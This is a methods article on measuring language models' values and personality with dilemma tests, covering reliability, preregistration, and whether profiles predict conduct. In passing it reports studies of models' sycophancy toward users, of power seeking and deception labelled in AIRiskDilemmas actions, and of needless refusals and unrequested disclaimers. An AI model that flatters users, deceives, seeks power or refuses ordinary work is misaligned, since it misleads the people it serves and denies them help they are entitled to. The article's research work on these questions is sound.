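A coefficient depends on which models are tested. If the tester in the example adds several models trained to put loyalty first, the variance between models might double to 0.020. The coefficient for the 40-dilemma design would then rise from 0.65 to 0.79, even though the test measures each model no more precisely.

A tester who treats the models as a sample claims that the test would separate other models about equally well. Supporting this claim requires models from many developers, and five sizes of one model shouldn't count as five independent cases. Often the models are a fixed list, such as the eight a hospital is considering. Messing treats models as fixed because researchers usually choose them on purpose. For a fixed list, the differences between pairs of models, with their margins of error, are more useful than a coefficient.

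The coefficient is very uncertain when few models are tested. Even if a tester knew the true rates of five models exactly, the 95% interval for the variance between models in general would run from about a third of the estimate to eight times it. In the example, the coefficient for 40 dilemmas could then be from 0.41 to 0.94. With 20 models, the range would be 0.52 to 0.80. The model-by-dilemma component is easier to estimate, since five models and 40 dilemmas make 200 combinations. A study of five models can therefore report fairly trustworthy margins even though its coefficient is very uncertain.

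The software calculates variances by subtraction, so it sometimes produces a negative estimate. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) follows the usual practice of setting negative estimates to zero. An estimate of zero from five models may only mean that the study was too small to detect a difference.

### Yes-or-no answers

The formulas work best for scores that can take any value, but a single choice is either 0 or 1. The variance across repeated runs is therefore p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the honest choice. This variance is 0.25 when p is 50% and 0.09 when p is 90%, so a set of easy dilemmas will have smaller variance components than a set of close calls. A tester can't use components estimated from one set to plan a test with the other.

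One remedy is a generalized linear mixed model, which *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) applies to AI benchmarks. For yes-or-no answers, it usually models the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), on which a move from 90% to 95% is a larger change than one from 50% to 60%. Components on this scale don't translate directly into percentage points. A reasonable compromise is to plan the design with the 0-to-1 scores, then refit the data on the log-odds scale and check whether the same components dominate. When Messing did this for the knowledge test, the share due to questions hardly changed (72.2% and 71.4%), while the share due to prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%.

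### What a coefficient of 0.7 or 0.8 means

Psychologists often ask for a reliability of at least 0.7 in research and 0.8 or more when much depends on the score. These cut-offs are conventions from testing people, and there is no particular reason to use the same values for language models. If true rates and errors both follow a bell curve, a test with a reliability of 0.65 puts two randomly chosen models in the right order 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This rises to 82% at 0.7, 85% at 0.8 and 90% at 0.9. Whether 80% is good enough depends on the use, and a hospital choosing a chatbot may need a different standard from a newspaper ranking several.

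A high coefficient also has to be calculated across the relevant conditions. In Kishore's simulated data, repeated runs of one configuration agreed at 0.93, but the coefficient fell to 0.74 once prompts and models counted as sources of error. The gap can be much larger in real data. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, the models' scores correlated at 0.965 or more between sets of runs, but direct questions and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07.

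### Registering the analysis in advance

Every choice in this section gives a tester some freedom to pick a flattering result afterwards. Messing cites a re-evaluation by Baumann and colleagues, who found that deliberately choosing the model and prompt could reverse 68% of statistically significant effects in studies that used language models to label text. Preregistration, which means depositing a dated analysis plan before collecting data, removes most of that freedom.

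*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2026) recommends that the plan specify the unit of analysis, the stopping rule and how multiple comparisons will be handled. In a dilemma test, the unit is normally the dilemma, with its runs averaged. The stopping rule should be a fixed number of calls, because a tester who keeps adding runs until a difference becomes significant will eventually find one by chance. Eight models make 28 pairs, so comparing every pair on 16 values takes 448 tests. About 22 of these would look significant at the 5% level even if all the models were identical. The plan should therefore name the few comparisons that matter most and label the rest as exploratory.

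The plan should also contain the full text of every wording, the list of models, the treatment of refusals and the smallest difference worth reporting. The pilot comes before the plan because the pilot's components determine the design, and the main study then uses new dilemmas. Before the plan is deposited, someone else should run the analysis code on the raw pilot files. In Żatuchin's first version, a later step in the analysis notebook had replaced the study's data with synthetic data, and the published reliability figures came from the synthetic data.

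## Checking the profile against other behaviour

Suppose a model takes the honest option in 70% of dilemmas on every date, under every wording and through every service. The tester has balanced the options, so a habit of answering can't explain the result. This profile predicts the model's next answer to a dilemma well, but it may be a poor guide to how honest the model is in its other work. Every request behind it was a short story with two options and an instruction to choose. Training may have taught the model how decent people answer such stories without affecting how it reports a failed test to a client. Repeating the dilemmas can't settle this, because every repetition uses the same method.

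### One trait, two methods

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a check for this problem. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare the correlations. Scores for the same trait from different methods should correlate more strongly than scores for different traits from the same method. If they don't, the scores mostly reflect the method.

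Suppose a tester measures honesty and caution in 20 models, once with dilemmas and once with office tasks in which software logs what each model does. The table gives two invented sets of correlations across the models.

| Pair of scores | Scores reflect the traits | Scores reflect the method |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty in dilemmas, honesty in tasks | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| Caution in dilemmas, caution in tasks | 0.55 | 0.10 |
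| Honesty and caution, both in dilemmas | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| Honesty and caution, both in tasks | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the last column, models that look honest in dilemmas also look cautious in them, perhaps because they pick whichever option sounds more responsible. Their honesty scores poorly predict how they behave in their work. Real data can show a similar pattern. In the study of 25 models, the ranking from direct questions was unrelated to the ranking from short scenarios.

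Noise in either method lowers the correlation between them. A tester can correct for this by dividing the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. If the dilemma score has a reliability of 0.65 and the task score 0.70, an observed correlation of 0.45 implies a correlation of about 0.67 between the underlying tendencies.

Value rankings create another difficulty because one value can rise only if another falls, so the correlations between values are partly a product of the scoring. If 16 scores always add up to the same total and vary equally, the average correlation between two of them is −1/15. With only two values, it is exactly −1. A low correlation between two ranked values is therefore no evidence that they are separate traits. A better method is to measure each trait with its own dilemmas, for instance honesty against loyalty in one set and caution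 against speed in another.

### Questionnaires and conduct

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared 12 models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behaviour on four tasks. The models ranged from one with 1.5 billion parameters to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questionnaires covered self-regulation and the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The tasks were:

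- a card game that measures risk-taking, in which the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them
- a word-association test for social bias
- factual questions with two confidence ratings, which show whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy and whether it changes on review
- moral dilemmas that the model answers alone and then again after a user has taken the opposite view, as a measure of sycophancy.

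The expected direction of each association came from research on people. For example, agreeable people tend to conform, so a model that describes itself as agreeable should give way to the user more often.

Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, about what chance would produce. If the questionnaires had no connection with behaviour, about 5% of all associations would have been significant. There may therefore be some connection, but not the one the trait names suggest. The largest models did better. Across all its associations, GPT-4o matched the direction seen in humans 68% of the time and Qwen3 235B 82%, though only Qwen's result was clearly better than chance.

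The models' answers to the questionnaires were fairly steady. On five of the six traits, answers varied significantly less in instruction-trained models than in versions without that training, and the instruction-trained models were the ones that took the behavioural tasks.

The researchers then used prompts to give the models a personality. A prompt describing an agreeable character changed self-reported agreeableness much more than it changed sycophancy. An increase of one standard deviation in self-reported agreeableness multiplied the odds that the prompt was present by between 37 and 81, depending on the prompt's wording, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied the odds by between 0.95 and 1.4. A prompt describing strong self-regulation also raised the questionnaire score for self-regulation, but had no reliable effect on risk-taking.

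The results for single models are weaker evidence than they look. For each model, the analysis tested whether behaviour changed along with self-reports over 27 combinations of prompt, temperature and run. Personality tests for people are meant instead to predict how one person differs from another. If a model's self-reports hardly vary, the analysis has little variation to compare with behaviour. The persona experiment avoids this problem because its prompts changed the self-reports a great deal. But a model could play an agreeable character and still stand by its answer to a moral dilemma, so sycophancy may be the wrong behaviour to expect from it.

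Lin cites another unexpected result, from simulations of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter orders participants to give a learner electric shocks. Models prompted to be highly agreeable disobeyed much earlier than models without that prompt. Lin also cites a more encouraging result from Ma and colleagues, who measured whether models associate 5,000 neutral words with positive or negative sentiment. These scores correlated at more than 0.85 with the sentiment of text the models wrote. However, both measures concern the tone of language, so they are more alike than answering a dilemma and doing a piece of work.

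### Short choices and long answers

A tester can also keep the same dilemmas and change the method. In June 2025, Nair and Wang compared short and long answers to the DailyDilemmas scenarios, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters from five families. For the long answers, they prompted the models to give 5, 10 or 20 arguments, with those for the favoured action first and the most important values at the start. GPT-4o then picked out the arguments and labelled each with five values. If honesty first appeared in the second of ten arguments, for example, its position was 0.2. The researchers averaged each value's positions over all the answers that mentioned it, and gave higher scores to values that appeared earlier.

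Value scores from forced choices correlated only weakly with those from long answers. Agreement was somewhat better after instruction training but stayed low for the Mistral and OLMo models. Scores from long answers of different lengths also correlated weakly, although those from 10- and 20-argument answers agreed better with each other than with those from five-argument answers.

The measure based on the order of arguments gave such different results at another length that it could not have agreed closely with forced choices, so it is hard to say which method is at fault. The value labels also came from different models, GPT-4 for the actions and GPT-4o for the arguments. Huang compared balanced choices with the stance taken in free-text answers, not the order of their arguments, and found close agreement. Huang's models and dilemmas were different, so this only suggests that models may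 recommend the same action in both formats while stressing different values in its defence.

A third method is to ask a model directly about its values, and the results match its forced choices even less closely. Chiu and colleagues asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet which of two named values mattered more, covering every pair of 16 values in five wordings. They compared the resulting rankings with those from the models' choices in AIRiskDilemmas, their set of 3,000 dilemmas about AI systems. The correlation was −0.12 for GPT-4o and −0.32 for Claude. With 16 values, a correlation must be about 0.5 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the two rankings are best described as unrelated. For both models, privacy ranked fourteenth in the direct answers and first in the dilemma choices.

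### Rankings that did predict something

The best evidence for dilemma profiles comes from the same study. Chiu and colleagues took 28 models with published scores on HarmBench, which uses automated attacks to test whether models will help with cybercrime, biological weapons and misinformation. None of these requests appears in the dilemmas. A higher HarmBench score means a safer model. Six of the 16 values had ratings that correlated significantly with it:

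| Value | Correlation with HarmBench score |
|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.51 |
| Truthfulness | 0.43 |
| Respect | 0.40 |
| Care | −0.48 |
| Learning | −0.49 |
| Sustainability | −0.55 |

Six of the 16 correlations are significant, which is impressive because chance alone would produce about one. The profile also predicts behaviour across methods, since choosing between two actions is very different from resisting an attack. But the correlations are moderate. The largest accounts for only about 30% of the variation in the models' safety ranks, and no other would remain significant after a strict correction for running 16 tests. The 28 models also amount to fewer than 28 independent cases, because they include several sizes of the same product, such as three versions of GPT-4.1.

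Another, simpler explanation is that heavy training to refuse may lead a model both to pick the privacy-protecting option in dilemmas and to turn down harmful requests. Its refusals would then predict its safety as well as any value does. General capability could play a similar part. Among ten models in the study, capability had a correlation of 0.85 with how similarly a model ranked values for humans and for other AIs, so value rankings are not independent of capability. The study's main text reports no control for either factor.

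Chiu and colleagues also report that values predicted risky behaviour within AIRiskDilemmas. Power seeking was 0.22 times as likely when truthfulness supported the model's action as when it did not, and deception was 1.69 times as likely when care supported the action. These figures are much weaker evidence, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied both the values and the risks for each action. An action labelled "truthfulness" will seldom also be labelled "deception", whichever model chooses it.

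### When the model acts

Since models now do much of their work as agents, several studies from 2026 compare their answers with their actions. In *Agent-ValueBench*, Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks in simulated software environments, and found strikingly different value profiles in the two formats. They then tested 14 models on 4,335 such tasks. The instructions never mentioned the conflict, and a judge model scored each record of actions for both of the conflicting values.

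The profiles also changed with the harness, the software that gives an agent its tools and carries out its actions. Under the OpenClaw harness, Claude Sonnet 4.6's preference for predictability fell from 8.13 to 4.63, while Kimi K2.5's rose from 7.36 to 8.13. A tester therefore can't correct for a harness by adding the same amount to every model's score.

Dong and colleagues understate the differences between models when they conclude that changing the harness matters about as much as changing the model family. They compare the variation between harnesses on a single value, often more than 1 point, with gaps of 0.33 to 1.25 points between models' averages over a whole list of values. Averaging hides most of the differences between models. On respect for authority, for example, Grok 4.20 scored 7.80 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.09.

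Comparing two methods also requires checking that they measure the same thing. All 14 agents ranked privacy in the bottom three on one list of 14 values, while the leading models in AIRiskDilemmas ranked it first or second. The two rankings aren't comparable, because the first list comes from an inventory that uses "privacy" to mean time alone, while the dilemmas use it for personal data and boundaries.

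*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) tests moral choices with a cleaner design. A model first judges what someone else in a scenario should do. In a matched version, the model is the agent and acts through a tool, and software logs the action. The study measures the gap between judgement and action separately for each scenario, so contradictions in opposite directions can't cancel out. It concludes that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, determines whether a model acts on its own judgement. If so, a gap measured in one model may not be the same size in another.

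Games give a similar result. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models without an assigned persona showed more concern for others and for the environment in tasks designed to reveal their preferences than in strategic games, where they favoured their own payoff. Behaviour in one game helped predict behaviour in another, especially when the estimate of preferences also allowed for imperfect decisions. This gives some support to the view that models have dispositions, but suggests measuring those dispositions through behaviour.

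### The same gap in people

People's answers to dilemmas are imperfect guides to their behaviour too. Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, had students rate ten hypothetical trolley-type dilemmas. One to two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory and saw two cages connected to an electroshock machine, one with five mice and the other with one. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

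Of the students who read about the choice, 34% left the shock where it was, compared with 16% of those in front of the cages. Among the readers, each additional unit of preference for saving the greater number in the ten dilemmas was associated with 2.14 times the odds of pressing the button. For the real choice, the factor was 1.35, which wasn't statistically different from no effect. Students who had favoured the greater number in the dilemmas still pressed the button sooner, had fewer doubts and felt less uncomfortable.

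Bostyn et al.'s data can't establish their conclusion that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. The published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.7 to 2.7 for the real choice, which includes the imagined choice's 2.14. The students who only read about the choice also made it straight after rating the dilemmas, when consistency is easiest, while those who faced it in the laboratory had waited at least a week. On average, the laboratory group thought it slightly more likely than not that there would be no shock. In a commentary, Plunkett and Greene (2019) question the interpretation but agree that hypothetical judgements can't replace the study of real decisions.

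A single choice by a person or model is also hard to predict, because chance and circumstance affect it so much. A fairer test of a trait would use the average of many choices.

Expertise in ethics doesn't seem to close the gap between what people say and what they do. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) summarises studies in which professional ethicists behaved no better than their peers by most measures and returned library books less often. Since people have this gap too, a model with the same gap may still have a personality, but the gap means that dilemma answers alone can't establish one.

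### Looking inside the model

Some researchers look for character in a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes text. To find a persona vector, they record the activations while prompts make the model behave, say, sycophantically, record them again while it behaves normally, and subtract the second average from the first. Adding the resulting direction to the activations as the model writes makes its replies more sycophantic, and subtracting it makes them less so. Work on the "assistant axis" describes a broader direction, running from the usual helpful assistant towards other characters a model can play.

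These experiments are better evidence about causes than any profile, because researchers change something inside the model and see its character change. But a persona vector for honesty would show only that the model can be made more or less honest. The model's ordinary choices in dilemmas might still depend on something else, such as a habit of picking the second option or, in a gamble, a calculation of expected value.

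To support a dilemma score, the direction would have to meet two further conditions. Models, or versions of one model, with higher dilemma scores should have activations further along it. Shifting the activations along the direction should also change both the dilemma score and honesty at work. If only the dilemma answers change, the direction controls only how the model answers dilemmas.

Information inside a model doesn't always affect its behaviour either. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models navigating simple grid worlds. The models' internal representations of where things were and which moves were worth making were often more reliable than their moves suggested. The study didn't test moral behaviour, but it shows that someone who looked only at the representations would have overestimated how well the agents navigated.

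### Predicting conduct in advance

Before running any new task, the tester writes down which score should predict which action, in which direction and by how much. For example, the tester might predict that, in a group of 20 models, the five with the highest honesty scores will mention a failed test in a larger share of their reports than the five with the lowest, by at least 15 percentage points. A prediction such as "honest models will act honestly" is too vague to be proved wrong. Following Campbell and Fiske, the tester also names an action that the honesty score should not predict, such as whether an agent makes a backup before it edits a file.

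The tasks should not look like dilemmas, so they should not name values, list options or tell the agent to choose. One agent might have to write a one-page client summary of a folder of test logs, one of which records a failure. Another might have to write a reference for the user's friend from emails that mention missed deadlines. The tester can then check whether the summary includes the failure or the reference includes the missed deadlines, which is more objective than having a judge model rate the text's honesty.

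Each task also needs a version without the conflict, such as one in which the client has asked to hear about every failure. If the model still leaves out the failed test, it probably overlooked it. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* similarly adds context that makes one option explicitly permitted and acceptable to everyone involved. The tester should use many tasks and run them in the harness that people will use.

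The number of models matters as much as the number of tasks. A rank correlation between dilemma results and conduct has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant with eight models, but only about 0.45 with 20. A tester with only one model can instead predict how its behaviour will differ between situations, for example that the model will be less candid when the truth would hurt the user's friend than when it would hurt a stranger.

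Finally, the tester checks whether the profile predicts conduct better than simpler measures do. The obvious ones are how often a model refuses ordinary requests and how well it scores on a test of general capability. If x is a value score, y is conduct and z is the refusal rate, the correlation between x and y that remains after allowing for z is:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) × r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

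Refusal rates could explain most of the 0.51 correlation between privacy ratings and HarmBench scores, or only a little of it. If refusal rates correlated at 0.6 with the privacy ratings and at 0.8 with HarmBench, the correlation after controlling for refusal rates would be (0.51 − 0.48) / 0.48, or about 0.06, and the privacy rating would add almost nothing. If those two correlations were only 0.3 and 0.5, about 0.44 would remain, and the rating would be useful in its own right. The real values are unknown, but anyone with the 28 models' refusal rates could calculate them.

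The tester can fit one forecast from refusals and capability, fit another that adds the profile, and compare their errors on models left out of both fits. The second forecast should use only the one or two profile values named in advance, because 16 values can fit 28 models quite well by chance. It is best to leave out all of one developer's models at a time. Otherwise, a forecast for GPT-4.1 mini may succeed just because GPT-4.1 was in the data used to fit it.

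## Matching the wording of the claim to the evidence

Even when a profile predicts a language model's behavior, the tester still has to decide what to call the profile. Researchers disagree about whether "personality" is ever the right word for a language model, partly because they apply the word to different things.

### Two verdicts on personality tests

In March 2026, Zierahn and colleagues concluded that models answering Big Five questionnaires do not fully meet any of psychology's six criteria for a trait. For three criteria, this means only that the evidence is missing or mixed. Several studies had found similar scores on repeated tests, for example, but hadn't reported test–retest reliability. The evidence on inner causes and on behaviour is mixed. The evidence that models don't meet the other three criteria is stronger. Scores change with the prompt and the conversation partner, most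 models give the same socially desirable answers, and an item such as "I leave my belongings around" makes no sense for a model.

The same group (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) then gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families in *Personality Without Persons*. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variance in scores. Averaging many items can still bring out differences this small. If the 3% refers to single answers and the rest is independent noise, the average of 100 items would have a reliability of about 0.76.

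Four of the five traits also correlated with each other at 0.92 or more, so the questionnaire measured little more than one thing. It may have been how closely a model's answers match those of a well-behaved assistant, since instruction-trained models scored as more socially desirable than the same models without that training.

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires and 11 related tests. Each model answered them with 1,250 different prompts, which combined 50 short self-descriptions with five introductions and five ways of presenting the answer scale. In one self-description, the speaker likes mushroom ravioli and works in an animal shelter. For GPT-4o and the largest PaLM model, scores on the two questionnaires correlated at 0.90 on average. For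 models without instruction training, the correlation was close to zero.

These correlations are across 1,250 simulated profiles within one model. They show that a capable model answers two questionnaires consistently when it plays a character, but they don't show that the model has traits of its own. The researchers call the personality "synthetic".

They also used adjectives in prompts to set each trait at one of nine levels, then compared the models' questionnaire scores with social media posts written under the same prompts. The average correlation was 0.67, compared with 0.38 in earlier research on people. But the prompt influenced both measures. A model told to be extremely talkative will describe itself as talkative and write talkative posts, so the result mainly shows that prompts control style. Kocielnik and colleagues found that persona prompts made models' self-descriptions more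 consistent across conversations but did not make their behaviour on four tasks match those descriptions.

The two verdicts are compatible because a questionnaire can measure the character a model is playing without revealing any trait of the model itself. Loose wording hides this difference. The journal version of the study, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits* (2025), limits its claim to "some LLMs under specific prompting configurations". The summary in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* omits both limits and says that testers can measure chatbots' personality reliably.

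### Traits made for models

A third position is to keep the idea of a trait but drop the human names. Zierahn and colleagues suggest looking at how strictly a model follows instructions, how it writes and how readily it adapts. Lin proposes "computational analogs" of human traits. For instance, a model might have the analog of conscientiousness if its replies are well organised and keep to a goal, whether or not it has self-discipline.

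*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* tried this approach with 300 items about behaviour such as needless refusals and unrequested disclaimers. The answers formed five reliable traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. But when 151 people rated the models' replies to ordinary requests, their ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the models' self-descriptions. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as slightly more guarded. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, but even its uncertainty interval included zero.

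Better trait names therefore didn't make the models' self-descriptions accurate. But the human ratings correlated with ratings from other language models at 0.51 on average, and at 0.63 for guardedness, so observers were evidently picking up real differences in behaviour. Model-specific traits may well exist, and observing models' behaviour looks like a better way to find them than asking the models.

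Narrow descriptions also tend to predict behaviour better than broad ones. Kocielnik and colleagues compared Big Five items with statements about a particular task, such as an intention to turn over cards carefully in a card game. On risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, the specific statements correlated with behaviour at 0.22 to 0.67, compared with 0.06 or 0.07 for the best Big Five traits. These correlations were measured within a single conversation, with the model's earlier answers still in context, so this is a favourable case for prediction.

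In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin proposes a rule for naming what a test measures. The default label describes the measured behaviour. A label such as "conscientiousness-analogous" needs an argument that the behaviour plays a similar role to the human trait, and the plain human name needs evidence that the test measures the same thing in models and people. Under this rule, a score from 40 dilemmas is called a "rate of choosing honesty over loyalty" unless there is evidence that the test measures honesty in models as it does in people.

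### Inner causes and individual patterns

The disagreement is partly about whether personality requires an inner cause. The six criteria require one. Lin's workflow requires experiments on a model's internals only for claims that the model works like a human mind, not for descriptions of its stable behaviour. Defining personality as dispositions that last, recur, distinguish and predict doesn't require an inner cause either.

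A drawback of that definition is that even a spam filter could come close to having a personality. If a filter were always stricter than its competitors about unknown senders, attachments and foreign languages, anyone who knew this could predict what it would block. People who find it absurd to call this a personality probably think an inner cause is essential. No number of dilemmas will be enough for them, and they would need evidence from experiments that change something inside the model.

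Human trait names may miss the ways in which models differ from one another. *Machine individuality* reports individual patterns in word ratings that accounted for an average of 16.9% of the variation. This is compatible with the 3% for the Big Five, because a trait score averages over items and so removes much of such a pattern. For example, two models could give a set of words the same average rating for immorality but disagree about which words are immoral. Nobody yet knows whether these patterns predict behaviour. *Machine individuality* also cites a program that identified which model had written a text with 97% accuracy, but the program relied mostly on phrasing and formatting, and a recognisable style is weak evidence of distinctive values.

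### Weights, assistant or product

Developers write about training a model's "character", and major providers now offer "personality modes". These phrases can refer to three different things, and a trait may belong to only one of them.

A model snapshot has fixed weights, and those same weights can produce 1,250 simulated profiles. A trait of the weights would therefore have to appear no matter which character the model plays.

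The assistant is the default character that appears without special instructions. Instruction training does much to shape it. A developer could train a successor with different weights to behave the same way, and a prompt can suppress the character without changing the weights.

The product adds a system prompt, memory, filters and tools. These can change a score on their own, as AutoGen did with GPT-4o-mini's conscientiousness. Users can affect the result too. *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, quotes Serapio-García as saying that models change how they "mimic personality depending on the user".

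Testers can often locate a trait by changing one layer at a time. If a lean towards honesty disappears when they remove the product's system prompt, it belongs to the product. If it persists across many system prompts and several hosts but is absent before instruction training, it belongs to the assistant. Most dilemma tests use an API, so they test the assistant as one service runs it. A developer's account of the character it wanted can help testers choose what to test, but it isn't evidence that the training worked.

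### From questionnaires to dilemmas

Much of the evidence against personality in models comes from questionnaires, and only some of it applies to dilemma tests. Sensitivity to wording affects both kinds of test, as do answering habits like those Meyer and colleagues found, though testers can largely correct for the habits. A dilemma test that borrows its categories from a theory about people also faces the problem of traits that collapse into one.

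The complaint that questionnaire items are meaningless for a model mostly doesn't apply to dilemma tests. A model has no belongings to leave around, but it can sensibly advise Emma on whether to disclose her health status. The complaint that self-descriptions can differ from behaviour applies in part. Recommending an action to a user is part of a chatbot's ordinary work, so a dilemma that asks for advice can sample behaviour directly. A model's answer about what it would do itself in an imagined emergency is closer to a self-description.

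Direct questions and short scenarios ranked the 25 models in unrelated orders, so the failure of one format is poor evidence about the other. That study used only five scenarios for each tendency, compared with 20 direct questions, so noise may have hidden some agreement. Dilemma tests need their own evidence that they predict behavior, and the best evidence so far is a set of moderate correlations with safety scores.

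### The evidence for each claim

The table lists the evidence that each of the four claims about a model requires. Each row also requires everything in the rows above it. These requirements are a synthesis of the studies and checks described so far. No professional body has adopted them as a standard, and a stricter or looser version would be defensible.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | A sentence it would license | A finding that would defeat it |
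|---|---|---|---|
| The model gave these answers | Full prompts and replies, with the snapshot, provider, settings, date and refusals | "On 3 November 2026, Model X took the honest option in 28 of 40 dilemmas." | The records show that the scoring program counted refusals as choices |
| It answers this way under prompts of this kind | A varied set of dilemmas with balanced options, a margin of error based on the number of dilemmas, and a correct forecast for held-back ones | "In short dilemmas about work, Model X usually chooses honesty over loyalty." | The lean disappears when the options change places or the dilemmas are new |
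| It has a stable disposition | Equivalent wordings, several dates over some months, and a second provider or a reference copy where possible | "Model X's lean towards honesty in these dilemmas has lasted six months and doesn't depend on the wording or the host." | One equivalent wording removes the lean, or answers change between dates by more than they vary within a day |
| It has a personality | Several such dispositions that recur in different situations, set the model apart from others and correctly predict its conduct in other tasks | "Model X is more candid and more cautious than comparable models, both in its advice and in its own work." | Other models have the same profile, or refusal rates and general capability predict conduct just as well |

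When a claim fails, the tester can instead make the claim in the highest row that the evidence still supports. For example, a model whose dilemma choices don't predict how it behaves in its work may still have a stable disposition in dilemmas.

The last row doesn't require an inner cause. A reader who thinks personality must have one can accept the first three rows and reject the last.

### Rewriting a headline

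Suppose a newspaper announces that "Model X is a utilitarian" after the model chose to sacrifice a few people to save more in nine of twelve dilemmas, each posed once through one provider. Utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, counting everyone's equally. The dilemmas test only one consequence of this theory. A utilitarian would also have to give a stranger's welfare the same weight as a friend's.

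The result is also imprecise. An exact 95% confidence interval for nine out of twelve is about 43% to 95%, which includes 50%, so the model may have no lean. An accurate headline would be "Model X chose to save the greater number in nine of twelve dilemmas". The next table shows how the headline could change as more evidence arrives.

| New evidence | Headline if the check succeeds | Headline if the check fails |
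|---|---|---|
| Both orders of the options | "Model X mostly saves the greater number in twelve dilemmas, whichever option comes first" | "Model X's choices in twelve dilemmas depend on which option comes first" |
| 60 new dilemmas | "Model X usually saves the greater number in life-and-death dilemmas" | "Model X's lean towards the greater number doesn't extend to new dilemmas" |
| Five equivalent wordings | "Model X favours the greater number however testers word the dilemma" | "Rewording a dilemma changes Model X's choice" |
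| A second provider and a repeat after six months | "Model X still favours the greater number after six months, on two services" | "Model X's moral choices vary with the date or the service" |
| Seven models from other developers | "Model X favours the greater number more than its rivals do" | "Model X favours the greater number, and so do its rivals" |
| Predictions about other tasks | "Model X favours the greater number in dilemmas and in its own work" | "Model X favours the greater number in dilemmas but not in its own work" |

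Suppose every check succeeds except the last. Model X saves the greater number in 42 of the 60 new dilemmas, or 70%, with an interval from 58% to 82%. Under the least favourable wording, the rate is 64%, and the lower end of the interval is still just above 50%. The repeat tests give similar results. The other models average 55% on the same dilemmas.

The tester then has all eight models divide relief budgets between villages, having predicted in writing that Model X will choose the plan that helps more people at least 15 percentage points more often than the others. The difference is 2 points, with a margin of error of 8. That rules out the prediction, so the tester switches to the headline in the bottom right-hand cell. The tester shouldn't defend the original headline by calling the model "utilitarian in principle".

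Even if the forecast had been correct, the evidence would have supported a claim about only one disposition. Calling the model "utilitarian" would also require tests of impartiality, such as dilemmas in which the smaller group includes the user's friend. Claiming that it has a personality would require evidence of several other dispositions.

### What a published profile should disclose

Lin's workflow includes a list of minimum reporting items for each stage of a study. Adapted to dilemma tests and combined with the checks above, it comes to seven disclosures:

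1. The claim: which of the four it is, which situations it covers, and whether it concerns the weights, the assistant or the product.
2. The system: the snapshot, provider, system prompt, settings and dates, and whether anyone checked the service against a reference copy.
3. The dilemmas: how many there are, what they cover, who wrote them and who attached the values. The full text should be public, apart from any dilemmas reserved for later tests.
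4. The answers: the raw replies and scoring code, with refusals and response bias reported next to each preference.
5. The uncertainty: a margin of error that treats the dilemma as the unit, the result under the least favourable wording, and the spread across services and dates.
6. The comparisons: the same scores for other models, and every advance prediction about conduct with its result, including the wrong ones.
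7. The changes: departures from the registered plan, and any wordings, models or analyses that the tester tried and dropped.
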